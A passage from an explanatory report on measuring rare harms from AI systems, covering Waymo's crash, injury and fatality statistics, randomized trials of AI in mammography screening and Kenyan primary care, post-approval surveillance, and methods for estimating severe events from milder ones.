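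The IIHS data give a rough idea of how much empty cars lower the injury count. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty Waymo car, and 25 of those (81%) caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes (55%) involving an occupied one. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied cars' crashes, 29 crashes would have involved a known or possible injury instead of 21. Raising Waymo's latest injury count by the same proportion would take it from 183 to about 254 and lower the reduction from 82% to 75%.

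This is only an approximation, since occupied cars may also drive at different times and in different places. Waymo argues that empty cars are unlikely to explain most of its advantage, because its counts include people outside the car. The airbag results support this argument because they don't depend on whether anyone is inside.

Putting fewer people at risk is also a benefit, unless the empty miles add traffic. If half of the fleet's miles are empty, it drives two miles for every mile with a passenger, and its rate is 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles. That is 64% below the human baseline of 3.77, where every mile has at least a driver on board. Human ride-hail drivers also travel without passengers between rides, so a comparison with them would favor Waymo more.

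At 18% of the human injury crash rate, Waymo's cars could drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. Waymo understates this threshold when it says that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total traffic by more than 80%.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims can be counted without relying on police reports or on anyone's reading of crash descriptions. Di Lillo and colleagues, from Swiss Re and Waymo, counted liability claims, which people make against the insurer of a car they blame for their loss. An early study covering 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily injury claims.

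The later study covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims, compared with 78 expected for human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, compared with 26. Property damage claims were 88% lower (exact interval 78% to 95%), and bodily injury claims were 92% lower (exact interval 72% to 99%).

Liability claims leave out many crashes in which another driver was clearly at fault, so they are a better measure than crash counts of the harm a driver causes. This may be why the reduction is larger for injury claims than for injury crashes. But some people never file a claim, others file long after the crash, and a large company with cameras on every car may be better at disputing claims than an ordinary driver.

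### Has Waymo shown a lower rate of fatal crashes?

Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a separate test of fatal crashes, but it has published human baselines for them and plans to report its own results later.

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, people would have been in about six fatal crashes over the fleet's 271.3 million miles. The table shows roughly how often a fleet no safer than people would have no more than each number of fatal crashes listed. The last column uses the national rate of 1.7 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which gives 4.6 expected fatal crashes.

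| Fatal crashes | Probability at the IIHS rate | Probability at the national rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 1 or fewer | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| 2 or fewer | 6.3% | 16% |
| 3 or fewer | 15% | 32% |

At the IIHS rate, one fatal crash would be significant at the 5% level and two would not.

At least two fatal crashes happened within the 271.3 million miles. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents with Waymo's cars, lists one death in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding Tesla hit a group of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. The other is the Tempe crash. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the federal record, the Waymo was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian. A motorcyclist hit it from behind. Boing Boing (2025), citing local news and a statement by Waymo, reported that another car hit the motorcyclist less than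 a second later and drove away.

Both crashes count under Waymo's rules, which include every crash in which something touches a Waymo car in traffic, whoever is at fault. The company records the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence. It leaves out cars parked in a valid space and crashes without contact, because police data do not list such vehicles as part of a crash.

With two fatal crashes, the probability is 6.3%, so Waymo's result narrowly misses statistical significance in a one-sided test. If the police treated the second impact in Tempe, less than a second after the first, as a separate crash, only one fatal crash would count and the result would be significant.

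Neither crash appears to have been the Waymo's fault, but leaving both out would mean also leaving out human drivers who did not cause their crashes. The human count of 4,895 includes people who were hit while waiting at a light. If half of the people in that count had not caused the crash, the expected number would fall from six to three, and the chance of seeing none would be 5%, which is still a borderline result.

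More driving could soon make the result statistically significant. If the count stayed at two fatal crashes, the fleet would pass the one-sided test at about 285 million miles, which it would have reached less than a month after June 2026. The two-sided test that Waymo uses would require about 328 million miles. A third fatal crash would raise the one-sided requirement to 352 million. But checking repeatedly until the result became significant would raise the risk of a false positive above 5%.

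The human rate in this calculation is also uncertain. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of people's. Deaths are rarer at low speeds, so people driving on the same streets as Waymo might have had fewer than six fatal crashes. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of people's, and night driving is more dangerous.

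The 95% reduction in serious crashes can't be assumed to apply to deaths. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes were probably the two known fatal ones, whereas human drivers would be expected to have about 58 serious crashes, only about six of them fatal. If Waymo's serious crashes were fatal as often as people's, there would be about a 3% chance of at least two in three being fatal. This could easily be a coincidence in such a small sample, especially as the baselines for serious and fatal crashes cover different areas. But two fatal crashes against six expected is a 67% reduction, with an interval that includes no reduction.

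### Criticism and Waymo's replies

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in driverless car safety, has long argued that companies claim to save lives before they have driven enough miles to know. The calculation above supports that view, although the shortfall in miles is now small. In his 2022 book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Koopman also argues that a lower average risk is not enough. A fleet could reduce total deaths while shifting risk onto pedestrians, or while causing some crashes through driving that would count as negligent in a person.

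Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. This partly eases the concern about shifting risk, since these groups seem to benefit too. The figure for cyclists is less certain because its baseline is disputed. Crash rates can't settle the point about negligence, because that requires looking at how each crash happened.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, has warned that automation replaces drivers' mistakes with programmers' mistakes. One of her examples is a car that brakes for no good reason and is hit from behind. Waymo's crash record fits this example. Among the common crash types in the IIHS study, being hit from behind showed the smallest improvement, and its interval just includes the human rate. Waymo replies that its totals already include crashes in which someone hits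 a stopped Waymo car. Unnecessary braking may therefore be making the fleet less safe than it could be, but the fleet's overall crash rate is still lower than people's.

Hawkins reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Crash totals do leave out some possible harms. If a stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance and the patient died, the totals would not include the death because there was no collision. Human drivers block ambulances too, but nobody has a rate for them or for robotaxis.

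Another objection is that Waymo's staff or business partners produced most of the favorable studies. Waymo points out that journals reviewed its main papers and that anyone can download the crash lists, mileage and baselines to repeat the analysis. Peer reviewers cannot verify the mileage, however. Researchers at IIHS, which insurers fund, found 81% fewer injury crashes using a different way of handling unreported crashes. This is good evidence that Waymo's finding does not come from its choice of methods alone.

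Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study both exclude freeways for people as well as for Waymo, so the omission does not bias either result, but it does limit what they cover. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of people's police-reported crashes happened on freeways and interstates.

Critics also question whether the cars really drive themselves, since they can ask a remote worker for help. Waymo replies that the worker provides information about unusual situations and that an outside audit found its program in line with industry practice. The crash rate describes the whole service, including its remote staff, regardless of who solved a problem. It does not show how the software would perform without that help or with fewer workers per car. The federal data can't show this either, because they do not distinguish a worker who gives advice from one who steers.

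### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese fleets

Other American companies must report their crashes but not their miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 53 incidents in the IIHS sample, of which the researchers judged 10 possibly reportable. None of the 10 happened in driverless operation. At the human rate of 4.06 per million miles, people would have 10 such crashes in about 2.5 million miles, so Zoox's test cars had a lower rate than people only if they drove further than that. Cruise had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation, but outsiders can't calculate its rate either.

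Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, after the period that the IIHS study covers. At first, an employee rode in each car and could intervene, so those miles are evidence about the system and the employee together. As of July 2026, according to IIHS, Waymo was still the only company to provide driverless mileage. Tesla also publishes figures for customers who supervise its software, but they don't show how safe the software is without a driver, because those customers prevent an unknown number of crashes.

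These companies could show a lower rate of injury crashes with far fewer miles than Waymo has driven. A fleet with an injury crash rate 80% below the human rate could probably show that its rate is lower in a little over 4 million miles. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its mileage by month and location, and to separate driverless from supervised driving. They also want each crash to have a single record, injuries to be graded as the police grade them, and companies to stop blacking out the entire description in a report.

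Most of the information missing for Chinese fleets is about crashes. Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, announces how many rides and driverless kilometers it has completed. But NHTSA's order does not apply in China, which has no comparable public file of individual crashes. Even with such a file, researchers would need a new human baseline for each Chinese city, because American crash rates are not a fair comparison.

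## What clinical trials of AI can show about rare harms

A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without AI, and the patients treated without it serve as the baseline. The two groups differ in age, health and other characteristics only by chance, and the confidence interval accounts for those differences. Trips are not randomly assigned to robotaxis and human drivers, so researchers comparing their safety have to build a human baseline from other records.

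Randomization also reduces the problem of underreporting. If a cancer registry misses 10% of cases in both groups, the ratio between the groups stays the same, although there are fewer events to count.

Randomization does not make rare events more common. Suppose a ride-hail company tossed a coin to decide whether a robotaxi or a human driver took each trip. Routes, hours and weather would match on average, so the human trips would be a fair baseline. But at the national rate of 1.7 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the company would need about 2.9 billion miles in each group for 80% power to detect a halving of that rate.

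### How a non-inferiority trial works

Many medical AI systems are meant to save doctors' time, so the main safety concern is whether care gets worse. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers choose a margin, such as 20% more missed cancers, and estimate the ratio of the event rate with AI to the rate without it. The AI passes if the ratio's whole confidence interval lies below the margin, which here is 1.2.

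With x events in the AI group and y in the control group, the upper end of the 95% interval is about

R × e^(1.96 √(1/x + 1/y))

where R is the observed ratio of the rates. If the two kinds of care are equally good, 80% power requires about 15.7/(ln M)² events in each group, where M is the margin written as a ratio. Dividing that number by the event rate gives the number of patients.

| Margin | Events per group | Patients per group at 20 events per 1,000 | At 1.76 per 1,000 | At 0.1 per 1,000 |
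|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,728 | 86,000 | 982,000 | 17 million |
| 20% | 472 | 24,000 | 268,000 | 4.7 million |
| 50% | 95 | 4,800 | 54,000 | 955,000 |
| 100% | 33 | 1,600 | 19,000 | 327,000 |

If a harm is ten times rarer, a trial needs ten times as many patients, and cutting the margin from 20% to 10% almost quadruples the number. Researchers studying a rare harm are therefore under pressure to accept a wide margin. A trial with a 100% margin needs far fewer patients, but it can only show that AI does not double the harm.

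Mistakes in running a trial can also help a system pass. If some control patients receive the AI by accident, the groups become more alike. This tends to hide a benefit in a superiority trial and a harm in a non-inferiority trial.

### The MASAI trial

European screening programs usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in southwest Sweden, tested whether AI could make many of the second readings unnecessary. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on images scoring 8 or more. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

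The trial randomized 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and only 172 of the women who came for screening declined to take part. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for detection, recalls and workload.

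| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |

AI-supported screening met the 20% margin because the upper limit of the confidence interval, 1.18, was below 1.2. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. An outside radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase. Confirming a 12% reduction with 80% power would take about 590,000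 women in each group.

The trial only just passed. The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and two more cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval above 1.2.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explained their margin and sample size in an earlier safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. They set the margin by weighing extra interval cancers against the saving in radiologists' work, and expected 100,000 women to give at least 80% power. At the rates the trial recorded, it would have had 80% power only if AI really cut interval cancers by about 23%. If AI-supported screening were exactly as good as double reading, a trial of this size would pass only 24% of the time. The pass is therefore a modest sign that AI lowers the rate of interval cancers, though the trial could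 not confirm it.

EDITH, a larger British trial, may settle the question. Its trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women. Recruitment had not begun as of November 2025. If the two groups were equal in size and the control group had the same rate as MASAI's, a trial of that size would have 87% power to show non-inferiority at the same margin, even if AI brought no improvement.

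### What MASAI shows about missed cancers

The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of missed cancers, since some grow only after the screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer and found visible signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%).

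If the same share applied in Sweden, only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the control group would have been visible at screening. If the way radiologists read mammograms affects only those cancers, a method that doubled the number of visible misses would raise interval cancers by just 31%. MASAI's upper limit of 18% more interval cancers would therefore be compatible with up to about 58% more visible misses.

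The number of cancers that radiologists found is the stronger evidence that AI did not cause more misses. They detected 338 with AI and 262 without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

Sensitivity can rise without helping anyone, however, if the extra cancers would never have caused symptoms. Screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if all 76 had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had not changed, sensitivity would have risen to 78%. Hernström and colleagues give reasons to think many of the 76 did matter. Of these cancers, 53 were invasive, and the number of lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. Some of the rest may be slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught.

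### How many women would a mortality trial need?

MASAI followed women for about two years, too short a time to measure an effect on deaths. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". A surrogate outcome is an earlier or more frequent event that researchers measure in place of the one they want to know about.

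A rough calculation shows why they need one. MASAI's control group had 355 cancers, including interval cancers and those found at screening, or 6.7 per 1,000 women. If one in ten proves fatal within ten years, there would be 0.67 deaths per 1,000 women, or about 35 in a group of that size. The table shows the number of women needed for 80% power in a two-sided test.

| True reduction in breast cancer deaths | Women per group | Total |
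|---|---|---|
| 20% | 530,000 | 1.1 million |
| 10% | 2.2 million | 4.4 million |
| 5% | 9.1 million | 18 million |

With ten years of follow-up, a trial the size of MASAI would have 14% power to detect a 20% reduction in breast cancer deaths. The real effect is probably smaller. If interval cancers caused 40% of breast cancer deaths and AI prevented 12% of the deaths from interval cancers, breast cancer deaths would fall by about 5%, although finding other cancers earlier could add to the benefit.

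Trials with millions of participants are possible. Between 2009 and 2020, the University of Oxford's AgeX trial assigned 2.8 million younger women to test the effect of an extra screening invitation about three years before the usual starting age. But the expected effect would be smaller in a trial of AI, which compares two ways of reading the same image rather than an extra screening with none. The control group would also have to go without AI for years, because the difference between the groups would shrink once everyone's mammograms were read with it.

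### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers see most patients at Penda Health's primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. These officers train for three years and then spend a year in a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can ignore the advice.

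*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the launch of the tool at 15 clinics. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic. The comparison covered 20,589 visits with AI and 18,990 without. OpenAI recruited 108 doctors to judge the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which visits had used AI. After the first month, officers with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

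The study had plenty of power for these outcomes because the reviewers found errors often. The published figures imply that, without AI, about 35% of visits had a diagnostic error and about 57% had a treatment error. Most of these errors probably did little harm. The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error. Agreement between pairs of reviewers on diagnostic errors was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers saw only the written record, and officers with AI wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

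The patients' own reports were less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. These reports were missing for about 60% of patients. Patients' behavior can also be a misleading measure of quality. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted those medicines.

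A later trial at 16 Penda clinics measured outcomes more carefully. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers and followed their patients by telephone for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of family physicians judged each case without knowing the patient's group.

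Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. In a sample of 2,000 visits, reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better.

The table compares the two studies' power to detect a 20% reduction in each outcome. The figures for the later trial account for the grouping of patients by officer.

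| Outcome | Frequency without AI | Power to detect a 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic error, judged by reviewers (first study) | 35% | 99% |
| Patient not feeling better (first study) | 4.3% | 79% |
| Treatment failure (later trial) | 2.0% | 22% |
| Hospitalization or death (later trial) | 0.4% | 7% |
| Death (later trial) | about 0.06% | about 1% |

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which would have been a very large effect for an advisory tool. If AI Consult reduced errors by 15% and treatment failures by a similar amount, their trial would usually fail to detect the drop in treatment failures, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

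The trial recorded 27 hospitalizations and six deaths, and the panel attributed none of them to the AI. By the rule of three, AI could still have caused serious harm to as many as one in 1,560 patients, which is about the rate at which patients in the trial died from any cause (six in 9,347). The paper's abstract calls the tool safe, but its discussion says, more accurately, that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety. Detecting a 20% reduction in deaths would take about 1.1 million patients, or 1.7 million after allowing for the grouping of patients by officer.

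### The cost of randomizing doctors instead of patients

Both Kenyan studies randomized clinical officers rather than patients, a design called cluster randomization. An officer who used AI for only some patients could have applied lessons from it to the others. Korom and colleagues saw signs of such learning. The share of visits in which the AI's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% among officers whose alerts were hidden.

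The disadvantage is that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so a design effect applies, as it does when language models are tested on variations of a prompt. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies a correlation of only 0.0056 between patients of the same officer. On that assumption, their 9,347 patients provided as much information as about 6,200 independent patients.

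Running the trial longer to add patients per officer would help only up to a point, because with k officers and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of patients cannot exceed k/ρ. For 103 officers, that limit is about 18,000. Detecting a 20% reduction in hospitalizations and deaths would take an effective 194,000 patients, or about 3,200 officers with 90 patients each. The correlation is often lower for rarer events, which would raise the limit, but a trial of rare harms still needs many more clinicians as well as more time.

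Randomizing a small number of clusters also makes the groups less alike. At one clinic, the later trial had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, and at another, 24 and 329. Because of this imbalance, the adjustment mattered a great deal. Without it, treatment failure was about 8% more common with AI (interval roughly 23% lower to 51% higher, after allowing for clustering). Only the adjusted result would have met a 20% non-inferiority margin, but the researchers had not set a margin in advance.

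AgeX loses less information to clustering because it randomized about 20,000 screening batches, averaging 140 women each. MASAI randomized individual women, but a group of only 16 radiologists read all the mammograms, so its confidence interval applies to other women screened by the same radiologists. Less experienced radiologists might do better or worse with the software.

### Trials of doctors with AI and trials of AI alone

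In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman. In the Kenyan trial, an officer decided on every treatment. These trials measured how well people work with AI, and the results could be better or worse if the AI acted alone.

Officers in the Kenyan trial often departed from the AI's advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the AI's advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They may have stopped some bad advice from reaching patients, but they also ignored good advice. In the first study, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the AI had recommended giving oxygen, although it is unclear whether the officer saw the alert.

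MASAI offers a little evidence about AI acting alone. In the safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, the software gave 30,464 women in the AI group scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists found six cancers among these women, 2.5% of all the cancers found in the group. If the software had cleared them without a radiologist, screening would have missed at least those six cancers. But the radiologists knew the scores and may have looked less carefully at images the software rated as low risk.

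In a Spanish trial called AITIC, software labeled 19,917 of 31,301 screening examinations as normal with no radiologist involved, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening*. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this strategy found 15% more cancers than standard reading but also recalled almost 15% more women.

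Every woman in AITIC also had a standard double reading, according to the abstract republished by France's Institut national du cancer. Comparing two readings of the same mammogram removes the differences between women, so the researchers planned for only about 27,000 participants. The double reading also protected the women, since radiologists could still find a cancer that the software had dismissed. But because every woman had it, the trial cannot show whether women would have more interval cancers or deaths if they relied on the software. Showing that would require separate groups that received different care.

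People who ask a chatbot for medical advice at home have no doctor to check its answers. Reuters described a randomized trial of this situation in *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice* (2026). Researchers and doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and people who used AI to decide what to do in them made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as an internet search. Written scenarios are a safe way to find common mistakes, but they cannot measure the rate of harm because nobody in them can be injured.

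### Harms that appear after approval

Drug regulators have long accepted that trials before approval are too small to reveal rare harms. In 1998, the US licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea in infants. About 10,000 infants had received it in trials, and a few had developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, too few to distinguish from chance. Doctors reported more cases once the vaccine was in wide use, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 1999. Researchers later estimated the risk at around one in 10,000. Trials of the next two rotavirus vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000 infants.

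Reporting worked for RotaShield because the obstruction was sudden and unusual and often came within two weeks of a dose, so doctors suspected the vaccine. An error by diagnostic AI is much harder to recognize. A breast cancer found a year after a clear mammogram looks the same whether the software missed it, the radiologist missed it or it grew quickly. To report it as a device problem, someone at the hospital would have to retrieve the old image and its AI score and conclude that the software had contributed.

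US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could do so if they happened again. This system works best for visible failures, such as software that crashes or attaches a result to the wrong patient. The reports don't include the number of times hospitals used the device, so an event rate can't be calculated from them. Device rules don't cover some tools, such as AI Consult, which Kenya's regulator decided was outside its remit.

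Penda's records suggest how much voluntary reporting can miss. During the first study, staff filed 12 safety reports, two of them involving deaths, across nearly 40,000 visits. The later trial, which followed up with patients by telephone, found six deaths among 9,347 patients, a rate about 13 times as high. The comparison is rough because staff were meant to report only events that might be related to care, while the trial counted every death. But the safety reports alone could not have shown how many patients died.

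The 12 reports still helped explain what went wrong. AI Consult had run silently during the control group's visits, so Penda could check what advice clinicians would have seen. In three of the five control cases, including the death of a young adult with chest pain, it raised red alerts that might have prevented the error. In three of the seven cases in the AI group, it failed to suggest a safer option.

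Software also changes after approval, which drugs rarely do. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the MASAI mammograms so that researchers can run new versions of the software on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. This could reveal that a new version misses cancers that the previous one detected, without recruiting another 100,000 participants. It could not show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

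## Estimating severe events from milder ones

Reports collected after release show a rare harm only after people have suffered it, so researchers try to predict deaths and serious injuries from milder events, which happen often enough to count early. Every method for doing this assumes a relationship between milder and severe events, and a relationship that holds for people may not hold for an AI system.

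### Multiplying by the human severity ratio

The simplest way to estimate a system's severe events is to multiply its number of mild events by the human ratio of severe to mild ones. In Waymo's cities, human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles and 3.77 with any injury, so about one injury crash in 18 is serious. Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes by June 2026. At the human ratio, about 10 of these would be serious, but Waymo counted three.

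If Waymo's injury crashes were as likely to be serious as human drivers', three or fewer would be serious only 0.9% of the time. The difference is less certain than this suggests, because police reports could raise the count through October to seven, when about 13 were predicted. A shortfall at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

The prediction also depends on which milder event the analyst starts from.

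| Milder event | Waymo's count | Human serious crashes per 100 such events | Serious crashes predicted for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 13 | 10.4 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 13 | 20 | 2.6 |

Airbag deployments in the Waymo car give the closest prediction, perhaps because they usually mean that the car itself hit something hard. But 13 is a small count, and an analyst who chose this measure after seeing the results might be picking one that matched by chance.

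For deaths, the method's estimate is lower than the actual count. At IIHS's human rate of 2.2 drivers in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, we would expect about one fatal crash for 183 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars have had at least two. If that estimate were right, two or more would still occur 29% of the time by chance, so this is weak evidence that the method underestimates deaths. Still, a ratio that overestimates serious crashes may not overestimate deaths.

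Waymo's cars probably have few serious crashes partly because they have different kinds of crashes than human drivers do. Rear-end crashes make up 48% of the fleet's injury crashes but only 17% of those expected of human drivers, while crashes with other vehicles at intersections make up 8% instead of 39%. Rear-end crashes tend to be milder: human drivers have about 34 airbag crashes for every 100 injury crashes in rear-end collisions, compared with about 60 for every 100 at intersections.

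Crash type can't be the whole explanation, though. It should also have reduced the number of airbag crashes per injury crash, but at the human ratio Waymo would have had 78 airbag crashes, and it had 80.

Unreported minor injuries may account for some of the gap. If people leave more of them unreported than Waymo's correction assumes, the true human ratio is below one in 18, and the method should have predicted fewer serious crashes. But the true human injury rate would have to be 3.4 times Waymo's baseline to bring the prediction down from 10 to three. Unreported serious crashes would raise the prediction.

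Using a human ratio is riskier for a system that fails in ways people don't. A driver who notices a pedestrian late will usually still brake, which turns some potential deaths into minor injuries. Software that doesn't recognize the pedestrian may not brake at all. Such a system could have few minor crashes but a high share of deadly ones, so the human ratio would make it look much safer than it is.

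In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Most human drivers would have realized that someone might be under the car. A count of Cruise's minor collisions would not have revealed that its robotaxis could make this mistake.

### When a milder event is a valid surrogate

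A surrogate outcome is valid if the new system affects the severe outcome only through the surrogate, and if a given change in the surrogate leads to a consistent change in the severe outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice formalized the first condition in 1989. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the final outcome. For driving, this means an injury crash should be equally likely to be serious whether a person or software was driving.

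A surrogate can predict the severe outcome among untreated people and still be misleading about a treatment's effect on that outcome. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they often prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo.

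The drugs had reduced the number of irregular beats, the surrogate, but more than doubled the death rate, probably because they could also trigger lethal heart rhythms. Counting irregular beats could not reveal this second effect. Similarly, AI that lowers the number of interval cancers in breast screening will lower deaths by a similar proportion only if the remaining interval cancers are no deadlier than before.

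An imperfect surrogate can still be useful if the improvement is large. Let r be the system's rate of mild events divided by the human rate, and let c be how many times as likely its mild events are to be severe. Then

ratio of severe event rates = r × c

For Waymo's injury crashes, r is 0.18 and c is about 0.29, so the ratio for serious crashes is 0.05, the reported 95% reduction. If nobody had counted the serious crashes, c would be unknown, but the fleet would have more of them than people only if c were above 5.6. A system with 20% fewer injury crashes than people would have more serious crashes if its injury crashes were more than 1.25 times as likely as people's to be serious.

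Showing that c is stable requires data on both severe and milder events from several systems or places. Medical researchers can sometimes get such data by comparing many trials of similar drugs. For driverless cars, only Waymo publishes enough data to estimate c, and Waymo's value may not apply to a competitor with different sensors and software.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory avoids using a human severity ratio. Engineers have long used it to estimate the height of floods worse than any on record, and road safety researchers apply it to near misses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that a count of near misses does not by itself give the probability of a crash. Researchers try to estimate that probability from how quickly near misses become rarer as they become more severe.

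Analysts first choose a measure of severity that has a fixed value at the moment of a crash. A common one is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Analysts record its lowest value in each encounter and make it negative, so that higher numbers are more severe and a crash is zero.

They then keep only the encounters beyond a threshold u, for example those that came within 1.5 seconds of a collision (u = −1.5). A threshold that is too loose lets in ordinary driving, which may follow a different pattern from near misses, while one that is too strict leaves too few encounters to analyze. For a wide range of distributions, the values beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

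P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(-1/ξ)

The left side is the probability that an encounter goes at least y beyond the threshold, given that it passed the threshold. The scale σ sets how spread out the near misses are, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the probability falls at the extreme end. The analyst estimates both from the near misses, then sets y to the distance between the threshold and a crash. Multiplying that probability by the number of near misses per year gives the expected number of crashes per year.

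If the threshold is 1.5 seconds and σ is 0.3 seconds, then y/σ is 5 for a crash, and the predicted number of crashes depends heavily on ξ.

| Shape ξ | Probability that a near miss becomes a crash | Crashes per 1,000 near misses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 31 |

When ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit, which in this example is exactly where crashes begin when ξ is −0.2. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(-y/σ). When ξ is positive, the distribution has a heavy tail, so extreme events are more common than one might expect from the milder ones.

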